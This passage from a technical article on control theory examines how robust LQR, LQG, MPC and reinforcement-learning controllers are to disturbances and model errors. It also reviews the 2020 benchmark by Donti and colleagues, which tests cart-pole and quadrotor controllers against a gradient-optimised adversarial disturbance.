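and at least of order $\sigma_w^2\,\gamma^{-4}\,\eta^2$. The number $\nu$ measures controllability, the ease with which the command can move the state. It is the smallest singular value of the controllability Gramian, the sum of the matrices $A^tBB^T(A^t)^T$ over several steps, and it is small if some direction of the state hardly responds to the command. The number $\eta$ measures how easily disturbances can move the state when LQR is in charge. Robustness is cheap for a machine that the controller can push readily in every direction. It is expensive for one that the disturbance can push readily.

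A weak adversary shifts the optimal gain by an amount proportional to $\gamma^{-2}$. Because LQR minimises the nominal cost, a small shift in gain raises that cost in proportion to the square of the shift, and therefore to $\gamma^{-4}$. In the one-variable system $\dot x = x+u+w$ with weights 3 and 1, setting $\gamma = 4$ raises the gain from 3 to 3.15 and the nominal cost from 3 to 3.005. With $\gamma = 2$, the gain is 3.74 and the nominal cost is 3.10. This second controller remains stable under the disturbance $w = 2.5x$ that destabilised LQR, and its nominal cost is 3% higher than LQR's.

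Lee and colleagues tested the effect of controllability on a discrete variant of the double integrator, in which a parameter $\rho$ sets how strongly velocity changes position. They varied $\rho$ between 0.3 and 1.2 and gave the adversary an average power of up to 0.1. At low $\rho$, where the command has little influence on position, the robust controller's nominal cost was much higher than LQR's. The gap shrank steadily as $\rho$ increased, but the costs did not always fall, because a larger $\rho$ also amplifies the disturbances.

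They also simulated a linear model of a Boeing 747. Under pure random noise, LQR performed best, as it must, and the adversarially robust controller came close. When the mean of the noise varied slowly, and under the worst-case disturbance, the robust controller had the lowest cost of the four designs. The adversary's average power was limited, so it could raise the cost of a stable loop but not make the loop diverge. The results therefore measure how much performance is given up for robustness, but not how often LQR becomes unstable.

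The bounds predict trends better than amounts. They hold only for $\gamma$ above a threshold that depends on the system, so they do not cover the most cautious designs, where one would expect the greatest loss of performance. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, plotted the analogous bounds for estimating a single variable from noisy measurements. The lower bound stayed close to the true value, but the upper bound exceeded it by several orders of magnitude. In their simulations, a controller that had to estimate the state faced a steeper trade-off than one that could measure it, because poor controllability and poor measurements compounded each other.

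## Theory: optimal controllers that have no guaranteed margin

LQR's gain and phase margins hold for a controller that measures the full state and has no limits on its commands. An optimal controller can lack these margins if it works from incomplete measurements or plans under constraints. In both cases, there are examples where an arbitrarily small error destabilises a controller that is optimal for its nominal dynamics.

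### Optimal control from an estimate

Suppose a cart-pole has sensors for position and angle but not for the two velocities. LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian) control fills the gap with a Kalman filter, which runs a copy of the model alongside the machine and corrects it with every measurement $y$. LQR's gain $K$ then acts on the estimate $\hat x$ as if it were the true state:

$$\dot{\hat x} = A\hat x + Bu + L\,(y - C\hat x), \qquad u = -K\hat x .$$

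The matrix $C$ describes what the sensors measure. The filter gain $L$ minimises the average estimation error for random noise of known strength. If the system is linear and the noise is Gaussian, no other controller that uses only $y$ has a lower average cost.

In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle published a two-variable example in which this controller tolerates almost no error in the plant:

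$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_2 + m u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v .$$

The true strength of the command is $m$, and the designer assumes $m = 1$. Random noise $w$ of intensity $\sigma$ enters both equations at once, and the sensor noise $v$ has intensity 1. The cost is the long-run average of $q(x_1+x_2)^2 + u^2$. Both Riccati equations have simple solutions. The controller gain is $f$ on each estimated variable and the filter gain is $d$ for each, with

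$$f = 2+\sqrt{4+q}, \qquad d = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}.$$

Machine and filter together have four variables, and the loop is stable if all roots of the following polynomial have negative real parts:

$$s^4 + (f+d-4)s^3 + \big(2+(f-2)(d-2)\big)s^2 + \big(f+d-4+2(m-1)fd\big)s + 1-(m-1)fd .$$

This requires every coefficient to be positive. The last one is positive only if

$$m < 1 + \frac{1}{fd}.$$

Both $f$ and $d$ exceed 4, so the loop never tolerates a command more than 6.25% too strong. As $q$ or $\sigma$ grows, the limit approaches 1. A designer might well raise either one hoping to improve the loop, because raising $q$ is the usual way to ask for tighter control and raising $\sigma$ makes the filter follow the sensors more closely.

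The limit is the value of $m$ at which the machine can come to rest away from its target, say at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$. Holding it there takes a command of $1/m$. The filter's model uses full strength ($m = 1$), so its estimate of $x_1$ settles at $1/m$ instead of 1. The filter and controller gains amplify the gap $1-1/m$ into a command of $fd(1-1/m)$. The machine stays there indefinitely if this command equals $1/m$, which happens at $m = 1+1/(fd)$, so a tiny gap is enough when the gains are high.

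### Do sensible weights avoid the problem?

Doyle's example is unusual in that the same noise pushes both variables equally. The example would matter less if its result depended on unusual noise models or weights. The table shows what happens for $q = 1$ when the noise enters only the second equation, where the command also enters. The ranges follow from the polynomial above and its counterpart for the other noise model.

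| Controller | Where the designer assumes noise | $\sigma$ | Stable for $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQR, both variables measured | – | – | above 0.47 |
| LQG | both equations | 1 | 0.92 to 1.06 |
| LQG | both equations | $10^6$ | 0.90 to 1.0002 |
| LQG | second equation only | 1 | 0.91 to 1.08 |
| LQG | second equation only | $10^6$ | 0.52 to 6.05 |

When the assumed noise enters at the plant input, a very large $\sigma$ recovers most of LQR's tolerance. This technique, called loop transfer recovery, deliberately exaggerates the noise, so the filter is suboptimal for the real noise. The same exaggeration reduces the tolerance if the assumed noise enters both equations.

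In the rows with $\sigma = 1$, the weights do not look extreme, yet an error of about 10% in the strength of the command is enough to destabilise the loop under either noise model. The plant is hard to control, with two unstable modes and a single sensor, and many machines are easier. The counterexample does not show how often engineers with sensible weights would get such small margins in practice, so each LQG design needs its own check.

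### A policy found by searching on reward

A learning algorithm that maximises the same objective should find a similar controller. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) tested this on a version of Doyle's plant with time steps of 0.1 seconds and large weights on both the state and the noise. The optimal LQG controller kept the plant stable only for plant gains from 0.9802 to 1.0007, which allows a decrease of about 2% or an increase of 0.07%. Its phase margin was 0.07 degrees.

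The next step was to search for a policy without using the formulas for $K$ and $L$. The policy was a small linear system that turned measurements into commands, with four adjustable numbers and a two-variable memory. The search took 100 gradient steps from each of 30,000 random settings. The best policy had a cost 8.3% above the optimum and stayed stable for gains from 0.9633 to 1.0109, with a phase margin of 0.33 degrees. It was slightly more robust than the optimal controller, but any real machine would exceed these limits.

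Venkataraman and Seiler computed the expected reward and its gradient exactly, by solving matrix equations that contain the plant model, whereas PPO would estimate an advantage from noisy sample runs. They also drew the starting points from a box that contained the optimal controller. Their result therefore concerns the objective: a search that does well on average reward arrives at a fragile controller because the best controllers for that reward are fragile. They did not test PPO, so it remains open whether PPO would get as close to the optimum or stop at a more robust policy on the way.

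Venkataraman and Seiler's second example suggests that the robustness of a learned policy could vary from run to run. It is a simplified model of a flexible aircraft, with a slow rigid motion and a lightly damped vibration ten times faster. The optimal LQG controller had a disk margin of 1.0091. A disk margin of $m_d$ means that the loop stays stable for every gain between $1/m_d$ and $m_d$ and for a related range of simultaneous phase errors. They ran 25 searches over policies with one fewer internal variable than the optimal controller. The costs were between 0.0075 and 0.0085, against an optimum of 0.0072, while the disk margins ranged from 1.0131 to 1.31. Policies with similar average costs can thus tolerate very different gain errors, and the reward can't be used to identify the more robust ones.

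### What random perturbations in training recovered

Training with more process noise shrinks the margins on Doyle's plant, even though it is the obvious remedy. Raising the penalty on the state also shrinks them. Process noise comes from outside the loop and does not depend on the command, whereas a gain error changes the loop itself.

Venkataraman and Seiler multiplied the command by $1+\delta$ during training, with $\delta$ drawn uniformly between $-b$ and $b$. On Doyle's plant, they ran the training 20 times for each value of $b$ they tried, from 0 to 0.4. The disk margin rose with $b$, and so did the cost under nominal conditions. The aircraft model showed the same trade-off. They report the recovered margin only in plots, without numerical values, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

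The method plausibly works because a policy that is unstable for some fixed gains in the sampled range has a very large cost over a long run at those gains, and even a few such draws dominate the average. Random sampling can find this kind of weakness because $\delta$ is a single number, unlike the step-by-step disturbances in the earlier coin-toss example. The perturbations enter only at the plant input, so they do not train the policy against a wrong pole length or a force that grows with the tilt.

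### What the LQG example means for policies that see the full state

Doyle's example applies to controllers that estimate the state, either with a filter or with a policy that has memory. The benchmark's MBP and PPO policies receive the whole state, so the example gives no reason to expect them to be fragile. A full-state policy can have moderately suboptimal cost without losing much gain margin. In the one-variable system $\dot x = x+u+w$ from the earlier sections, LQR chooses $u=-3x$. Any linear policy within 8.3% of the optimal cost has a gain between 2.2 and 4.3, and remains stable when the command drops to half its strength. However, only those with a gain above 3.5 remain stable under the disturbance $w=2.5x$.

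The example matters once such a policy runs on a machine that measures only part of the state. If an engineer adds a Kalman filter in front of the network, or retrains it on raw measurements, neither the theory nor a successful full-state test applies to the new loop. The same is true of MPC. When no constraint is active, linear MPC with a suitable terminal cost is LQR, so adding a Kalman filter makes it LQG, and a stability proof that assumes exact state measurements no longer holds.

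### Why re-planning is stable on the nominal dynamics

MPC can have problems even with perfect measurements. Nominal MPC plans with a model that contains no disturbance. At each step it minimises

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell(x(k),u(k)) + V_f(x(N))$$

over the next $N$ commands, where $\ell$ is the cost of one step and $V_f$ the cost assigned to the final state. The plan must end in a terminal set $X_f$ around the target, in which some simple controller is known to work.

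The stability proof compares successive plans. Suppose the machine has executed the first command and reached the state the model predicted. The rest of the old plan, with one command from the simple controller added at the end, is still admissible. Its cost is lower than the old plan's by at least $\ell(x,u)$, the stage cost of the executed step. The new optimal plan is no worse, so the optimal cost $V(x)$ falls at every step and serves as a Lyapunov function.

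If a disturbance moves the machine slightly away from its predicted trajectory, the old plan may violate a constraint. The controller must then find a different plan, which could have a much worse objective value.

### An example with no robustness at all

*Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (Grimm, Messina and colleagues, 2003) presents cases where arbitrarily small disturbances keep the state far from the target, even though the planning problem always has a solution. The examples involve either state constraints or terminal constraints combined with short horizons.

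A system with two variables shows how a terminal constraint can do this:

$$x_1^+ = x_1(1-u), \qquad x_2^+ = |x|\,u, \qquad -1 \le u \le 1,$$

where the plus sign denotes the next time step and $|x|$ is the distance from the origin. Let the horizon be $N=2$ and require the plan to end exactly at the origin.

If $x_1 \ne 0$, only one plan is admissible. The second command must be 0, since otherwise $x_2$ would not end at zero, so the first must be 1 to bring $x_1$ to zero. Under the nominal dynamics, the state goes from $x$ to $(0,|x|)$ and then to the origin. When the controller re-plans at $(0,|x|)$, it chooses $u=0$ because $x_1=0$. The state therefore reaches the origin within two steps from every starting point.

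Now suppose a disturbance adds a small push $\delta>0$ to both variables at each step. After the first command the state is $(\delta,\,|x|+\delta)$. Because $x_1$ is no longer exactly zero, the only admissible plan again starts with $u=1$, and the same happens at every later step. Each plan schedules $u=0$ for the following step, but the controller never applies it. Meanwhile $x_2$ grows by at least $\delta$ per step, so a smaller $\delta$ slows the drift but does not stop it. Starting from $(1,1)$, the undisturbed system is at rest after two steps, while the system disturbed with $\delta=0.001$ is more than 2.4 units from the rest point after a thousand steps.

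If each state has cost $|x|^2$ and commands add no cost, the optimal cost of the plan is $|x|^2$ when $x_1=0$ and $2|x|^2$ for any nonzero $x_1$, however small. The nominal proof relies on the cost falling when the state reaches the line $x_1=0$, but the disturbance keeps the state off that line.

Planning one more step ahead ($N=3$) removes the problem. The controller can first apply $u=0$, which brings $x_2$ to zero, and then use the other two commands to remove the small $x_1$ that remains. This plan has cost $|x|^2+2x_1^2$, which approaches $|x|^2$ as $x_1$ goes to zero, so the cost no longer jumps at $x_1=0$. The disturbed state then stays near the target.

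Jumps of this kind come from the constraints. Rawlings (2022) explains in the lecture slides *Nonlinear model predictive control* that if the objective is smooth, the optimal cost can be discontinuous only if the set of admissible plans changes abruptly. In the example, moving off the line $x_1=0$ makes every plan that starts with $u=0$ inadmissible.

A state constraint can have the same effect. If a plan passes along the edge of an obstacle, the same commands would hit the obstacle after a tiny sideways push, and the best remaining route may be much longer. Teel's *Discrete Time Receding Horizon Optimal Control* describes systems for which certain state constraints let arbitrarily small disturbances hold the state a fixed distance from its target.

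### When nominal MPC is robust

Grimm and colleagues also showed that MPC can fail under arbitrarily small disturbances only if both the optimal cost and the feedback law are discontinuous somewhere inside the region where planning is feasible. This cannot happen for linear systems with convex constraints, so nominal MPC of these systems tolerates small bounded disturbances. *Model predictive control of linear systems with preview information* (Baldivieso Monasterios, 2018) uses this result as the starting point for controllers that also receive forecasts of the disturbance.

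Heath and Wills, in *The Inherent Robustness of Constrained Linear Model Predictive Control*, prove robust stability when the penalty on the command is high enough and the plant is stable without control. Their result does not apply to the cart-pole or the quadrotor, because neither is stable without control.

For nonlinear systems, *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC* (Allan, Bates and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions for robustness that a designer can arrange. The model and costs must be continuous, the commands must be bounded, and there must be no hard state constraints. The terminal set must consist of all states where $V_f$ is below some threshold. Within that set, the simple controller must reduce $V_f$ at each step by at least the cost of that step.

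These conditions create slack at the end of the plan. If the old plan ended on the edge of the terminal set, the appended command moves the predicted state strictly inside. A small enough disturbance shifts this endpoint by less than the slack, so the old plan remains admissible and the size of the disturbance limits any jump in the cost. In the two-variable example, the terminal set was a single point, which left no slack.

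The proof establishes input-to-state stability, which means that the effect of the starting state dies out and the remaining deviation is bounded by a function of the largest disturbance. This bound goes to zero as the disturbance does. The proof still holds if the solver runs out of time before finding the optimum, as it may on a nonlinear problem, provided that each plan it returns is admissible, is no worse than the old plan with its added command, and meets an extra cost condition near the target.

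Allan and colleagues replace hard state constraints with penalties steep enough that the controller satisfies the constraints whenever possible. No planner can guarantee that the constraints always hold, because a disturbance may push the machine across a boundary regardless of the plan. If that happened with hard constraints, the solver would have no admissible plan and a backup routine would have to take over.

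A discontinuous cost does not by itself destroy robustness. Allan and Rawlings (2018), in *Inherent robustness of discontinuous MPC*, prove this for a system that looks like a prime candidate for failure:

$$x_1^+ = x_1+u, \qquad x_2^+ = x_2+u^3 .$$

No continuous feedback law can stabilise this system. The controller plans three steps ahead and the plan must end exactly at the origin, so there is no slack. The optimal cost jumps along the curve $x_2=x_1^3/9$, which reaches the origin. Without a disturbance, however, the first command always moves the state into a region that the curve does not enter. Far from the origin, the state lands too far from the curve for a small disturbance to push it across. Near the origin, a disturbance can push it across, but the jump in cost there is small.

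All these theorems prove that some positive disturbance bound exists, but they do not give its size, so we cannot use them to determine whether a drone would survive a gust of 1 metre per second or of 10. Robust MPC, which the 2020 benchmark includes, instead puts the disturbance bound into the planning problem.

### Errors in the model

Input-to-state stability guarantees only that the machine ends up near its target, which is pessimistic when the effect of a modelling error vanishes at the target. For example, a wrong pole length has no effect on a cart-pole that is upright and at rest. *Beyond inherent robustness* (Kuntz and Rawlings, 2024) shows that in such cases nominal MPC can bring the machine all the way to its target.

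They require quadratic costs, a terminal set of the kind just described, a model whose derivatives in the state and command are continuous, and a target that remains an equilibrium whatever the unknown parameters $\theta$ are. The optimal cost then satisfies

$$V(x^+) \le V(x) - a|x|^2 + s(|\theta|)\,|x|^2,$$

where $a > 0$ and $s(|\theta|)$ goes to zero with the size of the error. Both terms shrink at the same rate near the target, so if $s(|\theta|)<a$ the cost falls everywhere and convergence is exponential. The parameters may change at every step, which means the theorem covers an adversary as long as it stays within the bound.

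It is the discrete-time, nonlinear relative of the small-gain condition in the previous section, but it leaves the size of the bound open.

An optimal controller can have no margin for model error when the dynamics are not smooth. Kuntz and Rawlings give a one-variable counterexample in which the next state is the square root of $|x+(1+\theta)u|$, with the sign of $x+(1+\theta)u$. Near the target the controller is $u=-x$, which would reach zero in one step if $\theta$ were 0. If $\theta$ is not 0, the size of the state becomes $\sqrt{|\theta||x|}$ after one step and eventually settles at $|\theta|$, because the square root is infinitely steep at zero and magnifies small errors there.

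The tolerance to gain error can be large on systems that are easier to control. For $x^+=x+(1+\theta)u$ with commands limited to $\pm1$ and a two-step horizon, the loop converges for any true gain between 0 and 3.3 times the modelled gain. Above that range the state oscillates, but the command limit keeps the oscillation bounded.

Kuntz and Rawlings also simulated swinging a pendulum from hanging to upright with a horizon of 20 steps, or two seconds. The controller assumed a motor gain of 5, ignored air resistance and used a crude time discretisation. The response was severely underdamped when the true gain was 14, and the loop lost stability when it was 25. With a true gain of 1, the motor could not overcome gravity. They kept the errors constant within each run, so these results are weak evidence about a worst case that varies in time.

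The theorem requires the target to remain an equilibrium despite errors in the model. For a cart-pole, the upright position is still an equilibrium if the modelled mass is wrong. But a quadrotor that is heavier than its model sinks at the modelled hover thrust, so the theorem does not apply unless the controller also estimates the correct thrust.

### What the MPC results mean for neural policies

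MBP and PPO policies do not solve a constrained problem while the machine runs, so they cannot fail the way the two-variable example did. Their networks are normally continuous functions of the state, with a bounded slope. If such a policy makes the nominal closed loop converge exponentially, a Lyapunov function with a bounded slope also exists, by a standard converse theorem that Rawlings sets as an exercise. The loop must therefore tolerate some nonzero disturbance.

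Obstacle avoidance is an exception. *Hybrid MPC* (Tuna, Sanfelice and colleagues) observes that if a digital controller must steer around an obstacle or towards one of several separate targets, its tolerance of measurement noise vanishes as the sampling period goes to zero. This holds for any feedback that depends only on the current measured state, including neural policies of that kind. The controller has to switch between passing on the left and passing on the right along some dividing line, and near that line noise can reverse the choice at every sample before the machine has moved far enough to settle it. Balancing a pole near upright and hovering at a point involve no such choice.

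The positive theorems for MPC do not cover MBP, because they rely on comparing each new plan with the rest of the old one, and a trained network does not plan at run time. A continuous policy is not guaranteed to tolerate usefully large disturbances either. In the one-variable system, the policy $u=-1.01x$ is smooth and makes the state converge exponentially under the nominal dynamics, but a disturbance of 2% of the state makes it diverge.

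## The 2020 benchmark experiment: systems, controllers and adversary

None of these theorems gives the size of disturbance that a trained network can withstand, so it has to be measured. Donti and colleagues (ICLR 2021) ran LQR, MBP and PPO on the same simulated machines and attacked all three with disturbances under the same bound. They wanted to show that a neural policy can come with a proof of stability, and they used the three unprotected controllers as baselines. Some of their design choices suit that aim better than they suit estimating how often such controllers fail.

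### A linear model plus a bounded disturbance

The five main systems are all NLDIs:

$$\dot x = Ax + Bu + Gw, \qquad \|w\|_2 \le \|Cx+Du\|_2 .$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ form the linear model, and $G$ determines which equations the disturbance enters. Within the bound, $w$ can depend on time, $x$ and $u$ in any way, even with jumps. One can also write $w = \Delta(t)(Cx+Du)$, where $\Delta(t)$ is an unknown matrix of norm at most 1, so the disturbance amounts to a second feedback loop with an unknown gain. The one-variable system $\dot x = x+u+w$ with $|w|\le 2.5|x|$ is an NLDI with $A=B=G=1$, $C=2.5$ and $D=0$.

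Robust LQR comes directly from this model. Take $u=-Kx$ and a Lyapunov function $V=x^TPx$. The most harmful $w$ points along $G^TPx$ and has the full permitted size, so the largest possible value of $\dot V$ is

$$2x^TP(A-BK)x + 2\,\|G^TPx\|\,\|(C-DK)x\| .$$

The design requires this to be at most $-\alpha V$. Replacing the product $2ab$ in the second term by the larger quantity $a^2+b^2$, and writing $S=P^{-1}$, $A_c=A-BK$ and $C_c=C-DK$, gives the sufficient condition

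$$A_cS+SA_c^T+\alpha S+GG^T+SC_c^TC_cS \preceq 0,$$

which means that the matrix on the left has no positive eigenvalue. A change of variables turns it into a linear matrix inequality, a type of constraint that standard solvers handle well. Among all solutions, Donti and colleagues take the one with the smallest trace of $(Q+K^TRK)S$.

That trace is only an upper bound on the nominal cost, averaged over a spread of starting states set by $G$, so robust LQR can be more conservative than the disturbance requires. In the one-variable example, any gain above 3.5 withstands the adversary, and a gain of 3.5 has a nominal cost of 3.05. With $\alpha$ close to zero, this procedure selects a gain of about 4.6, which has a nominal cost of 3.37, compared with 3 for plain LQR. Part of the gap in average cost between robust LQR and a neural policy may therefore come from the design procedure rather than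 from robustness itself.

### The cart-pole as an NLDI

Let $p$ be the cart's position, $\varphi$ the pole's angle from upright, $m_c$ and $m_p$ the masses of cart and pole, and $\ell$ the pole's length. The equations of motion are

$$\ddot p = \frac{u+m_p\ell\dot\varphi^2\sin\varphi-\tfrac12m_pg\sin2\varphi}{m_c+m_p\sin^2\varphi},$$

$$\ddot\varphi = \frac{g\sin\varphi-\ddot p\cos\varphi}{\ell} .$$

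Near upright, $\sin\varphi\approx\varphi$ and $\cos\varphi\approx1$. Substituting the first equation into the second and dropping products of small quantities leaves

$$\ddot p \approx -\frac{m_pg}{m_c}\varphi+\frac{u}{m_c}, \qquad \ddot\varphi \approx \frac{(m_c+m_p)g}{\ell m_c}\varphi-\frac{u}{\ell m_c} .$$

(The paper prints the last coefficient as $-1/m_c$. That agrees with its own derivative only for a pole of length 1.)

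The disturbance $w$ is whatever the linear model leaves out. To bound it, Donti and colleagues stack state and command into one vector $\xi=(x,u)$ and look for a symmetric matrix $F_i$ for each equation such that

$$w_i^2 \le \xi^TF_i\,\xi$$

at every point of a grid. A linear program picks the $F_i$ that leaves the smallest gap between the two sides. The error in each acceleration involves only $\varphi$, $\dot\varphi$ and $u$, so 50 values per variable give a grid of 125,000 points. Placing the square roots of the $F_i$ on top of one another gives a matrix $M$ with $\|M\xi\|^2=\sum_i\xi^TF_i\xi$, which bounds the total squared error. The columns of $M$ that multiply the state form $C$, and the column that multiplies the force forms $D$.

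The cart-pole's error depends on the force, so $D$ is not zero. A controller that pushes harder lets the adversary apply a larger disturbance.

### The planar quadrotor as an NLDI

For the quadrotor, let $p_x$ and $p_z$ be the position, $\varphi$ the tilt, $\omega$ its rate of change, and $v_x$ and $v_z$ the velocities along the drone's own axes. The commands $u_r$ and $u_l$ are the right and left thrusts beyond the $mg/2$ that each side supplies to hover. With mass $m$, moment of inertia $J$ and distance $\ell$ from the centre to each thruster, Donti and colleagues use

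$$\dot p_x = v_x\cos\varphi-v_z\sin\varphi, \qquad \dot p_z = v_x\sin\varphi+v_z\cos\varphi, \qquad \dot\varphi=\omega,$$

$$\dot v_x = v_z\omega-g\sin\varphi, \qquad \dot v_z = -v_x\omega-g\cos\varphi+g+\frac{u_r+u_l}{m}, \qquad \dot\omega=\frac{\ell\,(u_r-u_l)}{J}.$$

The linear model is

$$\dot p_x=v_x,\quad \dot p_z=v_z,\quad \dot\varphi=\omega,\quad \dot v_x=-g\varphi,\quad \dot v_z=\frac{u_r+u_l}{m},\quad \dot\omega=\frac{\ell\,(u_r-u_l)}{J}.$$

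The commands enter the full equations linearly, so they contribute nothing to the error, and $D=0$. The procedure for fitting $C$ is the same as for the cart-pole.

The table gives the settings for both machines, with angles in radians (0.2 is about 11 degrees).

| | Cart-pole | Planar quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| Region covered by the fit | position ±1.5, velocity ±2, angle ±0.2, angular velocity ±1.5, force ±10 | positions ±1, velocities ±0.6, tilt ±0.15, angular velocity ±1.3 |
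| Starting states | position ±1, angle ±0.1, at rest | positions ±1, tilt ±0.05, at rest |
| Time step | 0.05 s | 0.02 s |
| Length of a run | 10 s | 4 s |
| Adversary re-optimises every | 0.5 s | 0.2 s |
| Adversary looks ahead | 2 s | 0.8 s |

Donti and colleagues published their code, but the paper does not give the fitted $C$ and $D$ or the masses and lengths. Readers therefore cannot work out from the paper alone how strong the disturbances were in newtons, or compare them with a gust of wind.

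Two of the other three main systems are random linear systems with five state variables and three commands, one with $D=0$ and one with $D \neq 0$. The third is a microgrid, a small electricity network with a storage device and a solar inverter, for which the experimenters drew $C$ at random. All three run for 200 steps of 0.01 seconds.

### Eight controllers

| Controller | How it gets its rule | Proof of stability within the bound |
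|---|---|---|
| LQR | Riccati equation for the linear model | no |
| MBP | network trained by gradient descent through the dynamics | no |
| PPO | network trained on sampled runs | no |
| Robust LQR | the matrix inequality above | yes |
| Robust MPC | a similar inequality, solved afresh at each state | yes |
| RARL | reinforcement learning against a trained adversary | no |
| Robust MBP | MBP plus a projection onto stabilising commands | yes |
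| Robust PPO | PPO plus the same projection | yes |

Robust MPC is a 1996 algorithm by Kothare and colleagues. The solver sometimes fails to find a solution to the algorithm's inequality, and the benchmark's version then uses the robust LQR command until the solver finds one. RARL stands for robust adversarial reinforcement learning.

All training used what the paper calls the original dynamics. For the two machines, these are the nominal dynamics with a small random disturbance that respects the NLDI bound, and the average-case test uses them too. The networks were therefore trained under mild disturbances, but only RARL was trained against an adversary.

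Robust MBP received 1,000 gradient updates with 20 simulated runs each, or 20,000 runs in total. Robust PPO received 50,000 updates with 8 runs each, or 400,000 runs, and the experimenters kept the version that did best on held-out starting states. They don't report separate budgets for the non-robust versions. Training on the cart-pole took 25 minutes for MBP and 87 minutes for PPO on a laptop. The experimenters tried three learning rates for MBP but copied PPO's settings from its original paper, so a PPO policy tuned for these systems might behave differently.

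### A stabilising start that training can leave

MBP and PPO do not start from scratch. Their policy has the form

$$\pi_\theta(x) = -Kx + n_\theta(x),$$

where $K$ is the robust LQR gain and $n_\theta$ is an unrestricted network. If $n_\theta$ were zero, the policy would be robust LQR and would have its proof of stability. Training lowers the average cost and does nothing to preserve the proof.

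In the one-variable example, the starting gain is about 4.6, and the nominal cost falls steadily as the gain drops to LQR's 3. A network that learns $n_\theta(x)=1.6x$ produces this entire drop. When the gain passes 3.5 on the way down, the loop loses its tolerance for $w=2.5x$, but the nominal cost keeps falling, so the training signal gives no indication of the loss.

An unlucky initial policy is therefore unlikely to explain any divergence of MBP or PPO in the benchmark. However, the benchmark does not cover the more common practice of training the whole policy from random weights, which could produce more or less fragile controllers.

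### Random cost matrices

In every main system except the microgrid, the experimenters filled $Q^{1/2}$ and $R^{1/2}$ with independent draws from a standard normal distribution. No engineer would choose such weights for a cart-pole, because a random $Q$ might heavily penalise the sum of the cart's position and the pole's angular velocity but barely penalise some other combination.

The random draw of $R$ directly affects robustness. For the cart-pole, $R$ is the square of a single normal draw and has an 8% chance of falling below 0.01. Such a small $R$ penalizes control effort very little, which leads to high gains like those in Soroka and Shaked's example. For the quadrotor, $R$ is a two-by-two matrix that is almost never diagonal, so the classical LQR margins do not apply. In half of draws, the smaller eigenvalue is less than about 7% of the larger. The phase margin guaranteed by Chen's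 general bound is then at most 15 degrees, although the true margin may be much larger.

Choosing the cost weights at random guards against the suspicion that somebody picked a cost to make LQR fail, but a single draw may be unusual. For each controller and system, Donti and colleagues report one average over 50 starting states, with no spread across cost matrices or training runs. The benchmark can show that these failures happen, but not what share of sensibly tuned controllers would fail.

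### How the adversary works

In the NLDI systems, the adversary resembles an MPC controller with the opposite goal, and its command is the disturbance. For each policy, Donti and colleagues represent $w$ by a separate neural network and proceed as follows:

1. Start from the machine's current state and simulate the next 40 steps with the policy in the loop.
2. Add up the cost over those steps and use the chain rule to find how it changes with the weights of the disturbance network.
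3. Shift the weights in the direction that raises the cost, keeping $\|w\|\le\|Cx+Du\|$ at every step, and repeat.
4. Run the machine for 10 steps under the resulting disturbance, then optimise again from the new state.

A run of 200 steps contains 20 such optimisations. They took up most of the computing time in the cart-pole experiment, which lasted about three days. The procedure needs full access to the policy's weights and the dynamics. A designer would have this access, but natural disturbances such as wind do not depend on it. The procedure also tailors the attack to each controller, which is fairer than replaying one disturbance against all eight, because a push that degrades one controller's performance may not affect another's.

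### Disturbances that the machines could not produce

For the two machines, the bound comes from linearisation error, but the adversary can apply disturbances that no linearisation error could resemble.

Two of the cart-pole's four equations are already linear and have no error, because the cart's position changes at exactly the rate given by its velocity, and the pole's angle at exactly the rate given by its angular velocity. The same is true of two of the quadrotor's six equations, those for $\dot\varphi$ and $\dot\omega$. But both models set $G$ to the identity matrix and bound only the length of the whole vector $w$. The fit derived this bound from errors in the accelerations, yet the adversary can use the full disturbance to make the pole's angle drift while its angular velocity is zero, which no force on a real cart-pole does.

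The double integrator, the cart without a pole, shows that this can matter. With gains of 0.3 on position and 1.73 on velocity, the cart withstands any force smaller than 0.3 times its distance from the target. If the same bound also covers a second disturbance, added to the equation $\dot x=v$, the limit drops to 0.15 times the distance. At that limit, the second disturbance can hold the cart still at $x=1$ while its velocity variable is −0.13. The damping term then pushes the cart outwards, cancelling most of the position term's pull towards the target. This kind of disturbance affects heavily damped controllers most.

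The bound is also loose near the target. At a tenth of the deviation, the permitted disturbance is ten times smaller, but the linear model's real error shrinks faster. The quadrotor's error consists of products such as $v_z\omega$, so it is about a hundred times smaller. The cart-pole's is about a thousand times smaller if the force also shrinks tenfold. Relative to the real error, the permitted disturbance has grown by a factor of 10 on the quadrotor and 100 on the cart-pole. Without an extra disturbance, any linear controller that stabilises the linear model also stabilises the real machine close to its target, because the error vanishes faster than the state does.

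Other errors, such as a wrong pole length, do shrink in proportion to the state, which is a reasonable defence of the bound's form. Its size, however, comes from the curvature of the equations over a chosen region, not from an estimate of how wrong a measured length might be. Divergence in the benchmark means that a controller failed against a state-dependent disturbance of this size. It does not show that the machine's own nonlinearity would have made the controller fail.

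It is also unclear whether the adversary's disturbance replaced the linearisation error or was added to the full nonlinear equations. If it was added, the disturbance and the linearisation error together could exceed the bound.

### Bounds that hold only near the target

The fitted bound describes the real error only inside the region in the table. To choose that region, Donti and colleagues ran plain LQR on the original dynamics from 50 starting points and drew one box around all the states it reached. For the robust methods, they needed a level set of the Lyapunov function that contains all the starting states and fits inside the box, because a state that starts in such a set never leaves it. They call their procedure a simple heuristic that meets this requirement only approximately.

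LQR, MBP and PPO are not constrained to stay inside the box. Once the pole leans further than 0.2 radians, $\|Cx+Du\|$ still limits the adversary, but it no longer bounds the real linearisation error. The start of a divergence is therefore more informative than its later course. Exceeding the box's position limit alone does not invalidate the bound, because position does not appear in any of the nonlinear terms.

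Urieli (2024), in *Non-Linear $H_\infty$ Robustness Guarantees for Neural Network Policies*, objects that the robust method assumes linear time-invariant dynamics and so may fail to stabilise nonlinear systems. This is correct outside the box, but inside it $w$ covers the nonlinearity as long as the bound holds. The bound is checked only at the grid points, and Donti and colleagues concede that the bounds may be "slightly inexact". They knew of an exact alternative but rejected it because its bounds would have been looser.

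The robust controllers also had an advantage because they were designed with the exact $C$ and $D$ that later limited the adversary. The benchmark does not test how they perform when the designer underestimates the disturbance.

### What the gradient search may miss

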